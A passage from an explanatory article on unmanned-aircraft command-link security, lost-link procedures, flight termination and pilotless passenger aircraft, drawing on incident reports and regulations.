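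Authentication might not have saved the aircraft, because the people who sent the signal were presumably entitled to send it, though not to that aircraft. If both tests had used the same key, the authentication code would have been valid, so the receiver also has to check that the command is addressed to it.

The Goddard standard uses a 32-bit value that should differ from one spacecraft to the next. Both ends use the value in their calculations but never transmit it. A command for one spacecraft therefore fails on another, even if the two share a key. But the operator can also get this value wrong, and a ground station with the wrong value for its own aircraft will be locked out as completely as one with the wrong key.

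### Ways back in

Any emergency route that lets the rightful operator back in may also let in someone else. Remedies differ in which lockouts they end and what an attacker would need to exploit them.

| Remedy | Lockouts it can end | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spare keys | Lost, expired or mismatched keys | A copy of any one key |
| Timed return to unencrypted commands | Most, including failed decryption hardware if the commands bypass it | A jammer, a transmitter and patience |
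| Physical reset port | Most, but only on the ground | Access to the aircraft |
| A few commands open to all | Most, but only for those commands | A transmitter |

Spare keys involve the same trade-off as two radio channels when the receiver accepts a message from either. Suppose each key has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unavailable when the operator needs it and the same chance of being held by a thief. With two independent keys, the chance that both are unavailable falls to 1 in 100 million, but the chance that a thief has at least one rises to about 2 in 10,000. Storing both keys on the same computer would lose most of the benefit, because one failure could destroy both.

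According to NASA Goddard Space Flight Center, spacecraft on several missions switch automatically to a default key in an emergency. The operators later send an encrypted command to change to another key. A reset can also return the stored counters to zero, so the operators must keep their own record of the highest number they have used. Until their first new command arrives, the spacecraft could accept a recording of an old command encrypted with the default key. Using that key as seldom as possible reduces this risk because an attacker has fewer commands to record.

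Returning to unencrypted commands is more dangerous. The Goddard standard forbids commands with neither encryption nor authentication during operations, except under an emergency waiver with a documented plan for returning to protected commands. A backup link must at least have authentication. In the design the standard outlines, the order to drop encryption must be encrypted, so an operator who is locked out cannot send it and only automatic logic on board can make the change.

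That logic might use a timer, which drops encryption after a set period without a valid command. A spacecraft can wait days, but an aircraft with six hours of fuel needs a much shorter timer. If the period is 30 minutes, an attacker can jam the link for 30 minutes and then send unencrypted commands of his own. Jamming triggers the timer just as a lost key does, because the aircraft receives no valid commands in either case.

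Unprotected commands have the advantage of taking less time to send over a weak signal. The Goddard security fields add 26 bytes to a command, which would take about 21 seconds to send at ten bits per second. Removing only the encryption would save none of that time, because encryption does not lengthen the command. Almost all of the extra bytes hold the authentication code and the counter, so a designer who wants shorter commands has to give up protection against impostors or replays.

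Designers of heart implants face a similar choice. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger may need to reprogram the patient's defibrillator without its key, but the implant should not accept commands from anyone with a transmitter. Researchers have proposed implants that accept commands from an unknown device only at very close range. Others have suggested a wearable device that blocks such commands until a doctor removes it, or a key printed on the patient's skin.

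All three proposals assume that it is harder for an attacker than for a doctor to get close to the patient. A physical reset port on a parked aircraft relies on the same assumption, which guards and fences make reasonable. When an aircraft is flying with nobody on board, no one can get close enough to use the port. If it is carrying passengers, the person closest to the port might be a hijacker.

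Leaving a few commands open to all is the only remedy in the table that needs no key, no waiting and no access to the aircraft. But it is difficult to choose commands that a stranger could not misuse. "Land now" might be harmless over a field but deadly over a lake, and "return home" could be dangerous if a storm had closed the home airfield.

One test of an open command is whether it would give an attacker anything that jamming would not. An aircraft that receives nothing from its operator will eventually start its lost-link procedure, the stored behaviour for a failed command link. An open command that only started this procedure early would give a jammer little new power, although one short message is easier to send and harder to trace than continuous jamming. It would let a locked-out operator end the flight without waiting for the aircraft to detect the problem. The operator could not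 choose where the aircraft went, so its safety would depend on how well the procedure was planned before take-off.

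## What the aircraft does when no command can reach it

An unmanned aircraft that loses its command link can usually still fly because its engine, sensors and autopilot still work. Without further instructions, it may continue until its fuel runs out. The lost-link procedure supplies those instructions. Engineers write it as a series of states, each with a condition for moving to the next. The aircraft must work through them using only the information it carries or can sense.

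### From the first silence to the ground

Details vary and some aircraft skip steps, but a full procedure looks roughly like this.

| State | What starts it | What the aircraft needs to know | An error that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the silence | An expected message does not arrive | How often messages should come | Only the downlink has failed, so messages keep arriving |
| Wait | Several messages in a row are missing | How long it can safely continue as it is | It is about to land, or a hill lies ahead |
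| Try other channels | The wait runs out | Backup frequencies and keys | One fault has disabled every radio |
| Hold or climb | No channel works | Terrain and the limits of its airspace | Another aircraft is flying above it |
| Fly the stored route | The holding time runs out | Position, wind and remaining fuel | The route is out of date |
| Choose a landing place | The route ends or fuel runs low | Which sites are open and within reach | A site has closed since take-off |
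| Land | It arrives over the site | Height above the ground | A false height reading |
| End the flight | It cannot reach a site, or it nears a boundary | What lies below | A false position on a healthy aircraft |

How long an aircraft should wait before treating its command link as lost is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and responding quickly. Suppose the ground station sends a short message every second and the link loses one in ten at random. An aircraft that reacts to five missing messages in a row will raise a false alarm about once in 31 flight hours. If it waits for ten, false alarms come about once in 350 years of flight. Real losses cluster, because a wing can block the antenna for many seconds while the aircraft banks, so designers have to set a longer wait than this arithmetic suggests. During the wait, the aircraft continues with its last command, and at 50 metres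 per second it covers 1.5 kilometres in 30 seconds.

Only authenticated messages should reset the timer. Otherwise an operator with the wrong key would keep resetting it with commands that the aircraft rejects.

A link can also fail in only one direction. If the downlink fails, the operator's screens freeze or go blank, but messages still reach the aircraft, so it does not start its lost-link procedure. In May 2017, the ground station controlling an MQ-9A Reaper, a large armed drone, lost the downlink on final approach because another MQ-9A on the ground was transmitting at high power. According to the US Air Force, the pilot had already powered down the modem that connected the aircraft to a second control station, and the aircraft crashed. When only the downlink fails, the operator may be able to start the procedure by switching off the ground transmitter.

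A backup channel is most useful when it shares little equipment with the main one. In a Boeing patent, *Alternative communications for an air vehicle*, Spinelli (2019) proposes reaching the aircraft through its GPS receiver. The aircraft's transponder first sends a code to report the lost link. A satellite then transmits an encrypted order in a text field of the GPS signal, and the aircraft acknowledges it with another transponder code. The order might send the aircraft to a given location, bring it home or make it destroy itself. Spinelli estimates that an order could arrive in as little as half a second, and the scheme might need no extra hardware on board. But anyone who jammed GPS would block both the backup channel and the aircraft's main source of position.

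If no channel works, the aircraft may restore the link by climbing, because these radio signals travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth's curve blocks them. Over flat ground, a station can reach an aircraft flying at 100 metres from about 40 kilometres away, and an aircraft flying at 1,000 metres from about 130 kilometres away.

### Why returning home can be the wrong choice

Many drones fly back to where they took off, since the aircraft recorded that position at launch and the people there are expecting it. But the launch site may have moved. A ship that launches a drone and sails on at 15 knots is 28 kilometres away an hour later, so a drone that returns to the recorded position will arrive over open water.

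Wind can leave a drone without enough battery to fly home. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second and has enough battery for 20 minutes. In still air, it can fly 10 kilometres out and back in under 17 minutes. With a wind of 10 metres per second behind it, the outward leg takes less than six minutes, but the return takes nearly 17, so the battery runs out on the way back. The drone has to turn back while it still has enough charge for the slower leg, or land somewhere closer.

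The straight line home may also cross a ridge that the outward route went around. If a jammer or a badly adjusted transmitter near the base caused the loss of contact, flying home takes the aircraft towards the interference.

Designers can store several landing sites and let the aircraft pick the best one it can reach. Someone has to keep the list current, because an aircraft that has lost its link cannot learn that a runway has closed. A site that looks clear on a map can also have a small obstacle, such as a wire, across it. In November 2025, one of Amazon's delivery drones cut an internet cable in Texas, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*, although Amazon describes its procedure for ending a flight early as a planned safety feature.

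### Why controllers need the plan beforehand

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by predicting where each one will go. They cannot redirect a drone that has lost its link, so they have to direct other aircraft around it. To do that, they need to know its next turn, its altitude and when it will leave its holding pattern. If the controller's copy of the drone's flight plan has a five-minute hold and the drone's copy has a ten-minute hold, a drone flying at 60 metres per second could be up to 18 kilometres from where the controller expects it.

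As Spinelli explains, a pilot whose radio fails sets the transponder to 7600 and follows published rules, so controllers can work out what the aircraft will do. In the United States, unmanned aircraft similarly use the code 7400 when they lose their command link. Controllers can tell from this code that the link has failed, but not which route the aircraft has stored, so operators have to give them the route beforehand and report any change made during the flight.

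One argument against making the procedure too complex is that it makes the aircraft harder to predict. An aircraft that weighs the wind, its fuel and five possible runways may choose a better landing place than one with a fixed route, but nobody on the ground can be sure which runway it will choose.

### Three aircraft that did not turn back

On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of an armed MQ-9 on a combat mission over Afghanistan. It stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, according to the US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Harwood reports in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* that efforts to restore contact failed and an F-15E fighter hit the drone with a Sidewinder missile.

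Military documents that WikiLeaks later disclosed give a more complicated account. According to a summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010), the drone was heading for Tajikistan and the missile destroyed its engine. Its controller then regained control at the last minute and steered it into a remote mountainside. If that is right, the link returned in time for someone to choose the crash site but too late to save the aircraft. The Air Force did not know at first why it had lost control, and none of these accounts explains why a stored procedure had not turned the drone around. Few operators could send a fighter to shoot down an aircraft that they could no longer control.

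The US Navy lost its link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, on 2 August 2010, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. The helicopter should have returned to base but instead flew 23 miles north-northwest into restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, which took about half an hour, according to a New York Times report cited by IEEE Spectrum.

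FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the Navy found a software fault had allowed the helicopter to ignore its stored procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an operator's action had contributed. The fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. Lost-link software is idle for most flight hours, so a fault in it can stay hidden until it is first needed.

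The longest of these flights began on 31 January 2017, when soldiers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona launched a Shadow, a 450-pound Army surveillance drone, and lost contact almost immediately. Its software should have brought it back or made it circle, according to DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree 623 Miles Away* (2017). The Army searched the area, found nothing and concluded that the aircraft had probably disintegrated nearby. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it, missing a wing, in a tree near Denver.

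Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on unmanned systems policy, told Stars and Stripes that the Shadow had probably kept flying in the direction it was last pointing. The radar track does not quite fit this, because the drone flew east into New Mexico, then turned sharply through about 90 degrees and headed north. It may have been following the wrong stored instruction, or a fault may have turned it.

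Radar operators lost track of the Shadow after it had flown about 400 miles in five hours and ten minutes. At the same average speed, the remaining 232 miles would have taken another three hours, for a total of just over eight. A Shadow can fly for about nine hours, so it may have run out of fuel. The Army's investigation was still open when the newspaper published the radar track.

### When the link comes back

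Restoring the link can be dangerous too. On 22 August 2023, an MQ-9A touched down normally at Kanoya in Japan, and the pilot at the ground station pulled the throttle back to idle. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives a timeline of what followed.

| Seconds after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The aircraft loses the uplink and applies full power to go around |
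| 12 | It lifts off |
| 18 | The link returns, and the engine obeys the pilot's throttle, which is still at idle |
| 22 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, stalls and starts to descend |
| 29 | The pilot applies full throttle but also pitches the nose up steeply, which deepens the stall |
| 33 | It hits the runway |

The aircraft was a total loss, which cost $21.5 million. As its designers intended, the lost-link software had taken the aircraft away from the ground and people and regained the link. The danger came when control went straight back to a throttle that nobody had moved.

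The crew knew that the aircraft was going around but not that the lost-link software was flying it. Standard procedure was to match the throttle to the automatic setting or switch off the ground transmitter. Either step would have prevented the sudden loss of power. The investigators named the lost uplink and the crew's failure to take either step as the two causes. But the crew had only 15 seconds between losing the link and getting it back. A safer design might keep the automatic climb going until the pilot's controls match it or the pilot deliberately accepts control.

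### One fault that disables the procedure too

Even a well-designed lost-link procedure depends on the rest of the aircraft, which may have failed along with the radio. In June 2015, leaking fuel caught fire in the engine compartment of an MQ-1B Predator drone. The fire damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls, and the engine eventually stopped. The US Air Force concluded that this left the aircraft unable to fly its lost-link route.

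The evidence of such failures can also be lost with the aircraft. Another MQ-1B lost its link in September 2017 and never regained it. Searchers had not found the wreckage by the end of the investigation, and the US Air Force recorded the reason for the loss as unknown.

In February 2009, an electrical failure near Balad in Iraq cut all communications with a third Predator. The aircraft then ran a stored routine that shut down its engine and put it into an unrecoverable spin, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009). Nobody on the ground was hurt. A deliberate spin destroys the aircraft but brings it down near where the spin began. An aircraft that glides 15 metres for every metre of height it loses could instead travel 75 kilometres from an altitude of 5,000 metres, and nobody could choose where it landed.

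### Ending the flight on purpose

Flight termination sacrifices the aircraft to protect the people below. The simplest method on a small drone with several propellers is to stop the motors. Without air resistance, a 10-kilogram drone that stops its motors at 60 metres would hit the ground after about 3.5 seconds at roughly 34 metres per second, with an energy of about 5,900 joules.

A parachute that slows the drone to 5 metres per second cuts the energy to 125 joules. But the descent then takes 12 seconds, and a wind of 10 metres per second carries the drone 120 metres sideways, which could land it on a busy road 100 metres downwind. The motors also have to stop before the canopy opens, or the propellers may cut its lines. Below a certain height, the parachute doesn't have time to open.

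A rocket full of propellant is far more dangerous. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground tracks it and sends a radio command to destroy it if it goes off course. This requires good tracking data as well as a command link. In May 2017, badly configured ground equipment stopped passing on data from Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket, and safety officials destroyed the rocket although it was flying normally.

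An autonomous flight termination system tracks the rocket and decides on board whether to destroy it. Its computers use satellite navigation and inertial sensors to continuously calculate where the debris would land if the engines stopped at that moment. A rocket at an altitude of 30 kilometres, moving horizontally at 1,000 metres per second, would drop its debris about 78 kilometres ahead, ignoring air resistance. The system fires its charges if the predicted landing point crosses a boundary that the safety team set before launch. Other rules can apply if the rocket leaves its expected path or loses reliable position data for too long.

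Designers typically install two separate sets of equipment, either of which can destroy the rocket. As with two radios, this favours availability over integrity, so the rules that trigger destruction have to be right. In March 2024, the autonomous system on the Japanese rocket Kairos destroyed it about five seconds after lift-off. Its maker, Space One, later found that the first stage had produced slightly less thrust than predicted, which put the rocket outside limits based on that prediction.

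American launch rules require the system that terminates a flight to have a design reliability of 99.9%, with 95% confidence, where its failure could cause the most casualties. Demonstrating this by trials alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, so companies rely heavily on analysis and on testing each component beyond the conditions expected in flight.

On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, on 20 April 2023, the rocket lost engines and steering and began to tumble. The autonomous system issued the destruct command and the charges exploded, but the vehicle stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds, by Elon Musk's estimate. At the speed in the example above, a rocket would travel another 40 kilometres in that time. A second set of computers could not have fixed this, because the software made the right decision and the delay came from the explosives, which took longer than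 the engineers expected to break up the structure. SpaceX strengthened the system and tested it again before the next launch.

### Motors that stopped in the air

An aircraft should stop its motors after landing, when a spinning propeller can injure someone. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones stopped their motors in the air at a test range in Oregon, the first at 217 feet and the second, four minutes later, at 183 feet. A fall from 217 feet takes less than four seconds. Nobody was hurt.

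Faulty readings from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, indicated that the drones had landed, according to Bloomberg's account of the investigators' documents, carried in SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*. A software update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain, and the drones were flying in light rain that morning. The copy of the record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* lists the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update. Amazon paused its flights soon afterwards but said the crashes were not the main reason. According to FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the company wanted to deal with dust that was interfering with the altitude sensors.

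Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also had two squat switches, metal prongs that the ground pushes in when the drone lands. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that two of the three sensors had to agree before the software confirmed a landing. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. It called Bloomberg's reporting misleading, said it had found other ways to do what they did, and rejected the assumption that the switches would have prevented the crashes.

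Amazon is right that nobody can be certain. But if the MK27's rule worked as the source described, a false lidar reading could not have stopped the motors unless a switch had also failed.

Squat switches help only if the software requires them to agree with something else. In June 2019, Aurora Flight Sciences was testing an unmanned prototype of a passenger aircraft in Virginia when engineers noticed abnormal motor speeds and decided to land early. After a short descent, the lift motors went to idle and the aircraft dropped onto the runway. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the software accepted either a closed squat switch or a sudden change in acceleration as proof of a landing, and airframe vibration had caused such a change. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, but the landing logic did not use it in this test.

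If an aircraft needs two signs of a landing before it stops its motors, a stuck switch can leave the propellers turning on the ground. That mattered more for the MK27, which Amazon designed to land in customers' gardens. The MK30 drops its packages from about 13 feet and lands at Amazon's own sites, where staff can keep clear for a few more seconds if the motors are slow to stop.

### Testing the procedure, and what the rules require

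The easiest test is to switch off the transmitter over an empty range and watch what the aircraft does, but this covers only one kind of failure. A fuller programme might cover eight phases of flight, four kinds of link failure (uplink, downlink, both and intermittent), three delays before the link returns, and good or bad position data. Testing each of these 192 combinations ten times would take 1,920 flights, so engineers run most of them in simulation, often with the real flight computer connected, and fly a selection.

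The accidents suggest which tests to include. The Kanoya crash required the link to fail just after touchdown and return within seconds, while the throttle was still at idle. A test in which the link stayed off would have missed the problem. The Amazon crashes followed a software update, so passing a test with the old version did not guarantee that the new one would pass. Simulations can also miss conditions that no one has measured. Aurora's engineers had based their landing threshold on vibration they had already measured, and the accident flight exceeded it.

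American rules for small drones require the remote pilot to ensure that losing control of the aircraft, for any reason, will not create an undue hazard to other people, aircraft or property. They do not prescribe a particular lost-link procedure. European product rules are more specific, requiring several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces the risk to others.

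For riskier flights, such as those beside a crowd, European guidance can also require the operator to show that no single failure will carry the drone beyond a buffer around its planned area. A termination system that shares a battery or a GPS receiver with the autopilot would be unlikely to meet that standard, because the fault that sent the drone off course could also stop the system from ending the flight.

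## Aircraft whose passengers have no flight controls

If nobody aboard a passenger aircraft can fly it, it has to land itself, whereas a delivery drone in trouble can stop its motors and fall on empty ground. Some light aircraft with ordinary cockpits can already land themselves. These aircraft often have only one pilot, and in 2019 the avionics company Garmin introduced Autoland, a system that lands the aircraft if the pilot collapses.

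### One button for a passenger

A passenger starts Autoland by pressing a guarded button in the cockpit. The system can also start by itself when the pilot stops responding, for example after the autopilot makes an emergency descent because the cabin lost pressure. The software chooses an airport by comparing runway length, distance, fuel, terrain and weather. It sets the transponder to the emergency code, and a synthetic voice announces over the radio where the aircraft will land. A screen shows the passengers the route and the time remaining. The system then flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

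A pilot who recovers, or who never needed help, can cancel Autoland by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the control wheel. That makes a mistaken activation far less dangerous than it would be with the uninterruptible autopilot that Boeing patented, so Garmin could let the system start on fairly weak evidence. Air traffic controllers can't cancel Autoland or send it instructions, so they can only keep other aircraft out of its way.

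In 2020, regulators approved Autoland on three new aircraft, the Piper M600, the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet. Owners can also have it fitted to some older types. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 built in 1984 received the system in February 2025 (King Air Magazine), the first B200 to get it after regulators approved the modification (AIN, 2025).

### The King Air over Colorado

That aircraft made the first Autoland landing in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that it had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers when it developed a pressurisation problem. The operator's chief executive said Autoland activated on its own once the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels, according to Flying. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) cites the FAA as saying that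 the pilot had lost communication with controllers. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

Both pilots were conscious throughout. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that they deliberately left the system in control, which the operator called a "conservative judgment". This was reasonable because the pilots had grounds to doubt their own performance. Pressurisation had failed at 23,000 feet, and lack of oxygen impairs judgement before a person notices it.

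The flight is good evidence that Autoland can fly an aircraft to a runway in an emergency. It is weaker evidence of how the system would perform with only passengers aboard, because two pilots were watching and could have disconnected it if it had made a mistake.

The automated messages also wrongly indicated that the pilots were incapacitated. Autoland can detect incapacitation only through a lack of response. If someone on the ground had been able to take over, the messages would have seemed like strong grounds for overruling a crew that was awake and had made a sensible decision. The error did no harm on the King Air because the crew could still disconnect Autoland.

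### EHang's EH216-S

The EH216-S, made by the Chinese company EHang, has two passenger seats and no cockpit. It is electric, takes off vertically, weighs less than 650 kilograms and steers by changing the speeds of its rotors. China's aviation regulator, the CAAC, had no rules for such an aircraft, so in February 2022 it issued a set for this model alone. ICAO's *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022) reproduces them.

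An aircraft whose passengers have no flight controls flies its plan by itself. The ground crew choose the plan and set the area in which the aircraft may fly. They can also fly it manually, but the system must keep their commands within the flight envelope, much as an Airbus does with a pilot's commands. The design must also block any ground input to the lift and thrust controls that could cause an unsafe situation. If several ground stations are connected, a fixed order of priority determines which station's command the aircraft follows.

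The conditions list no flight commands for passengers, so a passenger who wants to land early has to ask the ground crew. Either can start a voice call, and the equipment must be able to answer automatically, which is useful if a passenger has fainted and cannot pick up. Cameras show the ground crew the inside and outside of the cabin.

Safe handling of a fault must not depend on a quick reaction from the ground. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and if one propulsion unit fails, the crew must not have to act immediately to keep the others running. The command links need backups, and if they use commercial mobile networks, the networks must belong to different providers. Using different providers removes one common cause of failure but perhaps not all, since two providers may share a mast or a power supply, and a stadium crowd using their phones can congest both networks.

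If every link fails, the aircraft must be able to continue independently, try to reconnect and respond according to its condition. The rules do not specify whether it should then carry on, turn back or land at once, but EHang has to put those procedures in the flight manual.

### What the certificate covers

EHang received a type certificate for the aircraft in October 2023, which means that the CAAC accepted the design as meeting its conditions. Many of these conditions are goals without figures, although EHang (2023) describes the regulatory framework as "rigorous and scientific". For example, catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", but the conditions don't say how improbable in numbers. EHang had to demonstrate compliance by methods that the CAAC approved, so an outsider can't tell from the published rules how safe the aircraft has to be.

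EHang has also promised more in its publicity than the certificate establishes. In 2016, it presented an earlier model in which the passenger would tap "take off" and "land" on a tablet. The 2022 conditions give the choice of route to the ground station instead. EHang promotes the aircraft for urban transport, but its plans after certification began with more modest flights. In a statement carried by 50SkyShades (2023), it discussed sightseeing and said it would gradually introduce flights beyond visual line of sight after a first phase of operations. A short sightseeing flight within view of the ground crew is a much easier test of an aircraft without controls than a trip across a city, where the crew depend entirely on the link.

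### Wisk's supervisor

Wisk, a Californian company owned by Boeing, is developing a larger pilotless air taxi. Boeing and Wisk's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023) describes aircraft carrying four to six people over 30 to 60 nautical miles. At the planned speeds, a trip would take between 15 minutes and just over half an hour.

In this concept, people's control over the aircraft depends on the task. Nobody can intervene in stabilising the aircraft. In an emergency, the aircraft starts a stored procedure, such as a diversion, which a person on the ground can override. Normal navigation follows a fixed sequence that a person has to start.

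The aircraft's supervisor cannot fly it remotely. Before departure, the supervisor reviews the flight plan, accepts legal responsibility for the flight, uploads the plan and authorises take-off. During the flight, the supervisor can select another route from a stored database and talk to air traffic control. If the link fails, the supervisor can no longer do either, and the aircraft continues on its approved plan. The supervisor would still be responsible for the flight.

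Each supervisor would watch up to three aircraft. If one aircraft has an emergency, the supervisor's colleagues can take over the other two. This works when emergencies are independent, but a storm or a GPS outage could affect many aircraft at once. Suppose ten supervisors are watching 30 aircraft and a storm puts ten of them in difficulty. If each of those ten needs one person's full attention, nobody is left to watch the other 20.

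Passengers would have a help button connecting them to ground staff who look after their health and safety. The button could also trigger emergency procedures. This would give passengers more power than the Chinese conditions give a passenger in the EH216-S.

| Aircraft | What a passenger can do | What people on the ground can do | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft with Autoland | Start an emergency landing | Clear other traffic away | The landing continues, since it needs no command link |
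| EH216-S | Call the ground crew | Choose the plan, or fly manually within limits | It flies on independently |
| Wisk's planned service | Call for help or trigger an emergency procedure | Select another stored route, or override an emergency procedure | It continues on the approved plan |

Wisk has not yet certified its aircraft, but says it has an active certification programme with the FAA. The current model, Generation 6, first hovered in December 2025. When a second Generation 6 joined the tests, Wisk still had to test the transition from hovering to flying on the wing, according to Military Aerospace's *Wisk expands autonomous eVTOL testing with second Generation 6 aircraft*.

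In October 2026, Wisk opened a landing pad at Hollister in California to test navigation in very poor visibility and landings without GPS. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) reports that a helicopter with a pilot aboard will make the first landings there, and that tests with the Generation 6 aircraft could last until early 2028. Archer Aviation, another air taxi company, agreed in August to buy Wisk and expects to complete the purchase by the end of 2026.

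### Why designers limit both passengers and the ground

Passengers have no training, and a frightened person may grab whatever is within reach. Some may be hostile. On an airliner, a locked door separates passengers from the controls. On a small air taxi, passengers sit where the cockpit would be, so any of them could reach a control stick if there were one, and there is no crew to restrain an attacker.

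Ground crew are easier to train and vet than passengers, but they learn of events late because of the delay on the command link. With a two-second delay, an air taxi flying at 120 knots travels more than 120 metres before its supervisor sees what has happened. An aircraft that balances on its rotors needs corrections many times a second, so nobody could stabilise it over such a link. The crew also see only what the sensors and cameras transmit.

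These arguments are strong against letting either party steer, but much weaker against letting them influence where the aircraft lands. A decision to divert can take half a minute, so a two-second delay hardly matters, and a passenger doesn't need to know how to fly to report that someone has stopped breathing.

### What a passenger may be the first to know

Boeing includes medical emergencies among the events that its system must handle. Cabin sensors may not be able to tell a sleeping passenger from an unconscious one, though another passenger can. The nearest landing site may be the wrong choice because the patient also needs treatment. Boeing's possible sites range from staffed landing pads to surveyed open spaces such as golf courses. For a heart attack, flying six more minutes may be worthwhile if an ambulance is waiting at the landing site.

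If there is smoke in the cabin, flying for the same six minutes could kill everyone aboard, so landing on the golf course may be the better choice. A passenger may smell smoke before a detector responds. The Chinese conditions require an extinguisher that passengers can reach, but they require a smoke or fire alert to the ground crew only where feasible. A single "land now" button would not let passengers specify which of these emergencies was happening.

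A wrong destination is less urgent but harder for the automation to detect. If someone loads the wrong flight plan, the aircraft can follow it perfectly and report no fault. The passenger may be the only person who notices. An electric aircraft has little energy in reserve and cannot always change course, so the passenger needs to contact someone early in the flight.

All these cases depend on someone hearing the passenger. Suppose that in a million flights, passengers press a help button 100 times in real emergencies and 1,000 times out of panic or mischief. Suppose also that the staff who answer recognise 90% of the needless calls but wrongly refuse 5% of the real ones, and that one call in 100 goes unanswered because the link has failed or the staff are busy.

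| Effect of the button | Unneeded landings | Real emergencies refused or unheard |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft diverts at once | 1,000 | 0 |
| A person decides | 99 | about 6 |
| A person decides, but the aircraft diverts if nobody answers | 109 | about 5 |

Diverting when nobody answers adds ten unnecessary landings and rescues about one flight. In practice it would probably rescue more, because the same fault can cause both an emergency and a failed call. An electrical fire, for example, can fill the cabin with smoke and cut off the radio.

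If half of the five refused emergencies in the bottom row end in a death, the button that diverts at once saves more lives than the bottom row's arrangement, as long as fewer than about one in 350 unneeded landings kills someone. Landings on a working pad should easily be that safe, but landings on a golf course with people on it might not be. Designers could therefore let passengers divert to a staffed pad without permission, but require a person or a smoke sensor to confirm the emergency before the aircraft lands on open ground. A troublemaker could still force diversions, but could not choose an arbitrary target.

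This calculation depends heavily on how often people would press the button needlessly, and no air taxi service has published enough data to estimate that. If they did so on one flight in 50, the table's top row would include 20,000 unneeded landings, and the service might become unworkable even if every landing were safe.

### Rules in America and Europe

The US rules that are furthest along for routine flights without a pilot aboard do not cover passengers. Under the current rules, Part 107, most commercial drones must stay within sight of a pilot or observers unless the operator has a waiver (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108 to make longer flights routine. The proposal would prohibit carrying people (DLA Piper, 2025). It would also limit drones to 400 feet above the ground and require them to take off from places with controlled access (Inside Unmanned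 Systems, *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*).

The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that a presidential order had set for the final Part 108 rule. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that on 10 July the FAA sent the rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. The text was not yet public. According to DroneXL (2026), the most disputed provision decides whether a drone or a crewed aircraft must give way at low altitude.

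It is therefore unclear whether the final rule will require a way to fly the drone manually. The training company Pilot Institute describes the proposal as focused on autonomous flight with minimal human supervision, so a general requirement for manual control seems unlikely. The rule could still require that someone be able to interrupt the automatic flight.

The FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* says the agency has finished updating its regulations for powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. The FAA wrote that update for aircraft with pilots, and it does not approve air taxis without them. Wisk is taking part in a federal trial programme in Texas and expects its flights there to help fill regulatory gaps in airworthiness, risk to people on the ground and pilot certification, which are most of the questions that a pilotless air taxi raises. In October 2026, the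 FAA published draft design standards for landing pads that postpone guidance for aircraft with no pilot aboard until it has done more research, AIN reports.

The EU's 2019 drone regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. It places drones that carry people in its strictest category, which requires both the aircraft and the operator to be certified. The EU's 2024 operating rules for air taxis cover aircraft with a pilot aboard.

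EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. An air taxi could avoid this gap in the guidance by using conventional software for its flight controls and emergency procedures. The gap would be harder to avoid if the aircraft used a neural network to decide whether a golf course was clear of people.

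China has gone further than either by certifying a passenger aircraft with no pilot aboard, but the certification conditions cover only one model. The CAAC said it would use the experience to write broader standards.

### Joby's Caravan

Joby Aviation, another Californian air taxi company, is testing some of the same ideas on an aircraft that still has a cockpit. Its J208 is a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft often used for cargo, converted to fly automatically. On 10 September, Joby announced in *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) that the aircraft had set out on a month-long trip from California to the East Coast and back.

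According to Joby, the pilot in command is a remote pilot on the ground, who supervises the flight, updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic control through the aircraft's radios. A monitoring pilot is aboard "for select operations". The announcement does not say which legs of the tour would carry one, so it does not show that the Caravan crossed the country with nobody aboard.

News reports can easily give the impression that an aircraft flew with no pilot aboard. In a 2025 demonstration during a military exercise, a Joby Caravan flew more than 7,000 miles around Hawaii and the Pacific. General Aviation News' headline was *Caravan flies 7,000 miles without a pilot* (2025), but Dayton Daily News' *The flight of 'Superpilot'* reports that a safety pilot was aboard to monitor the system.

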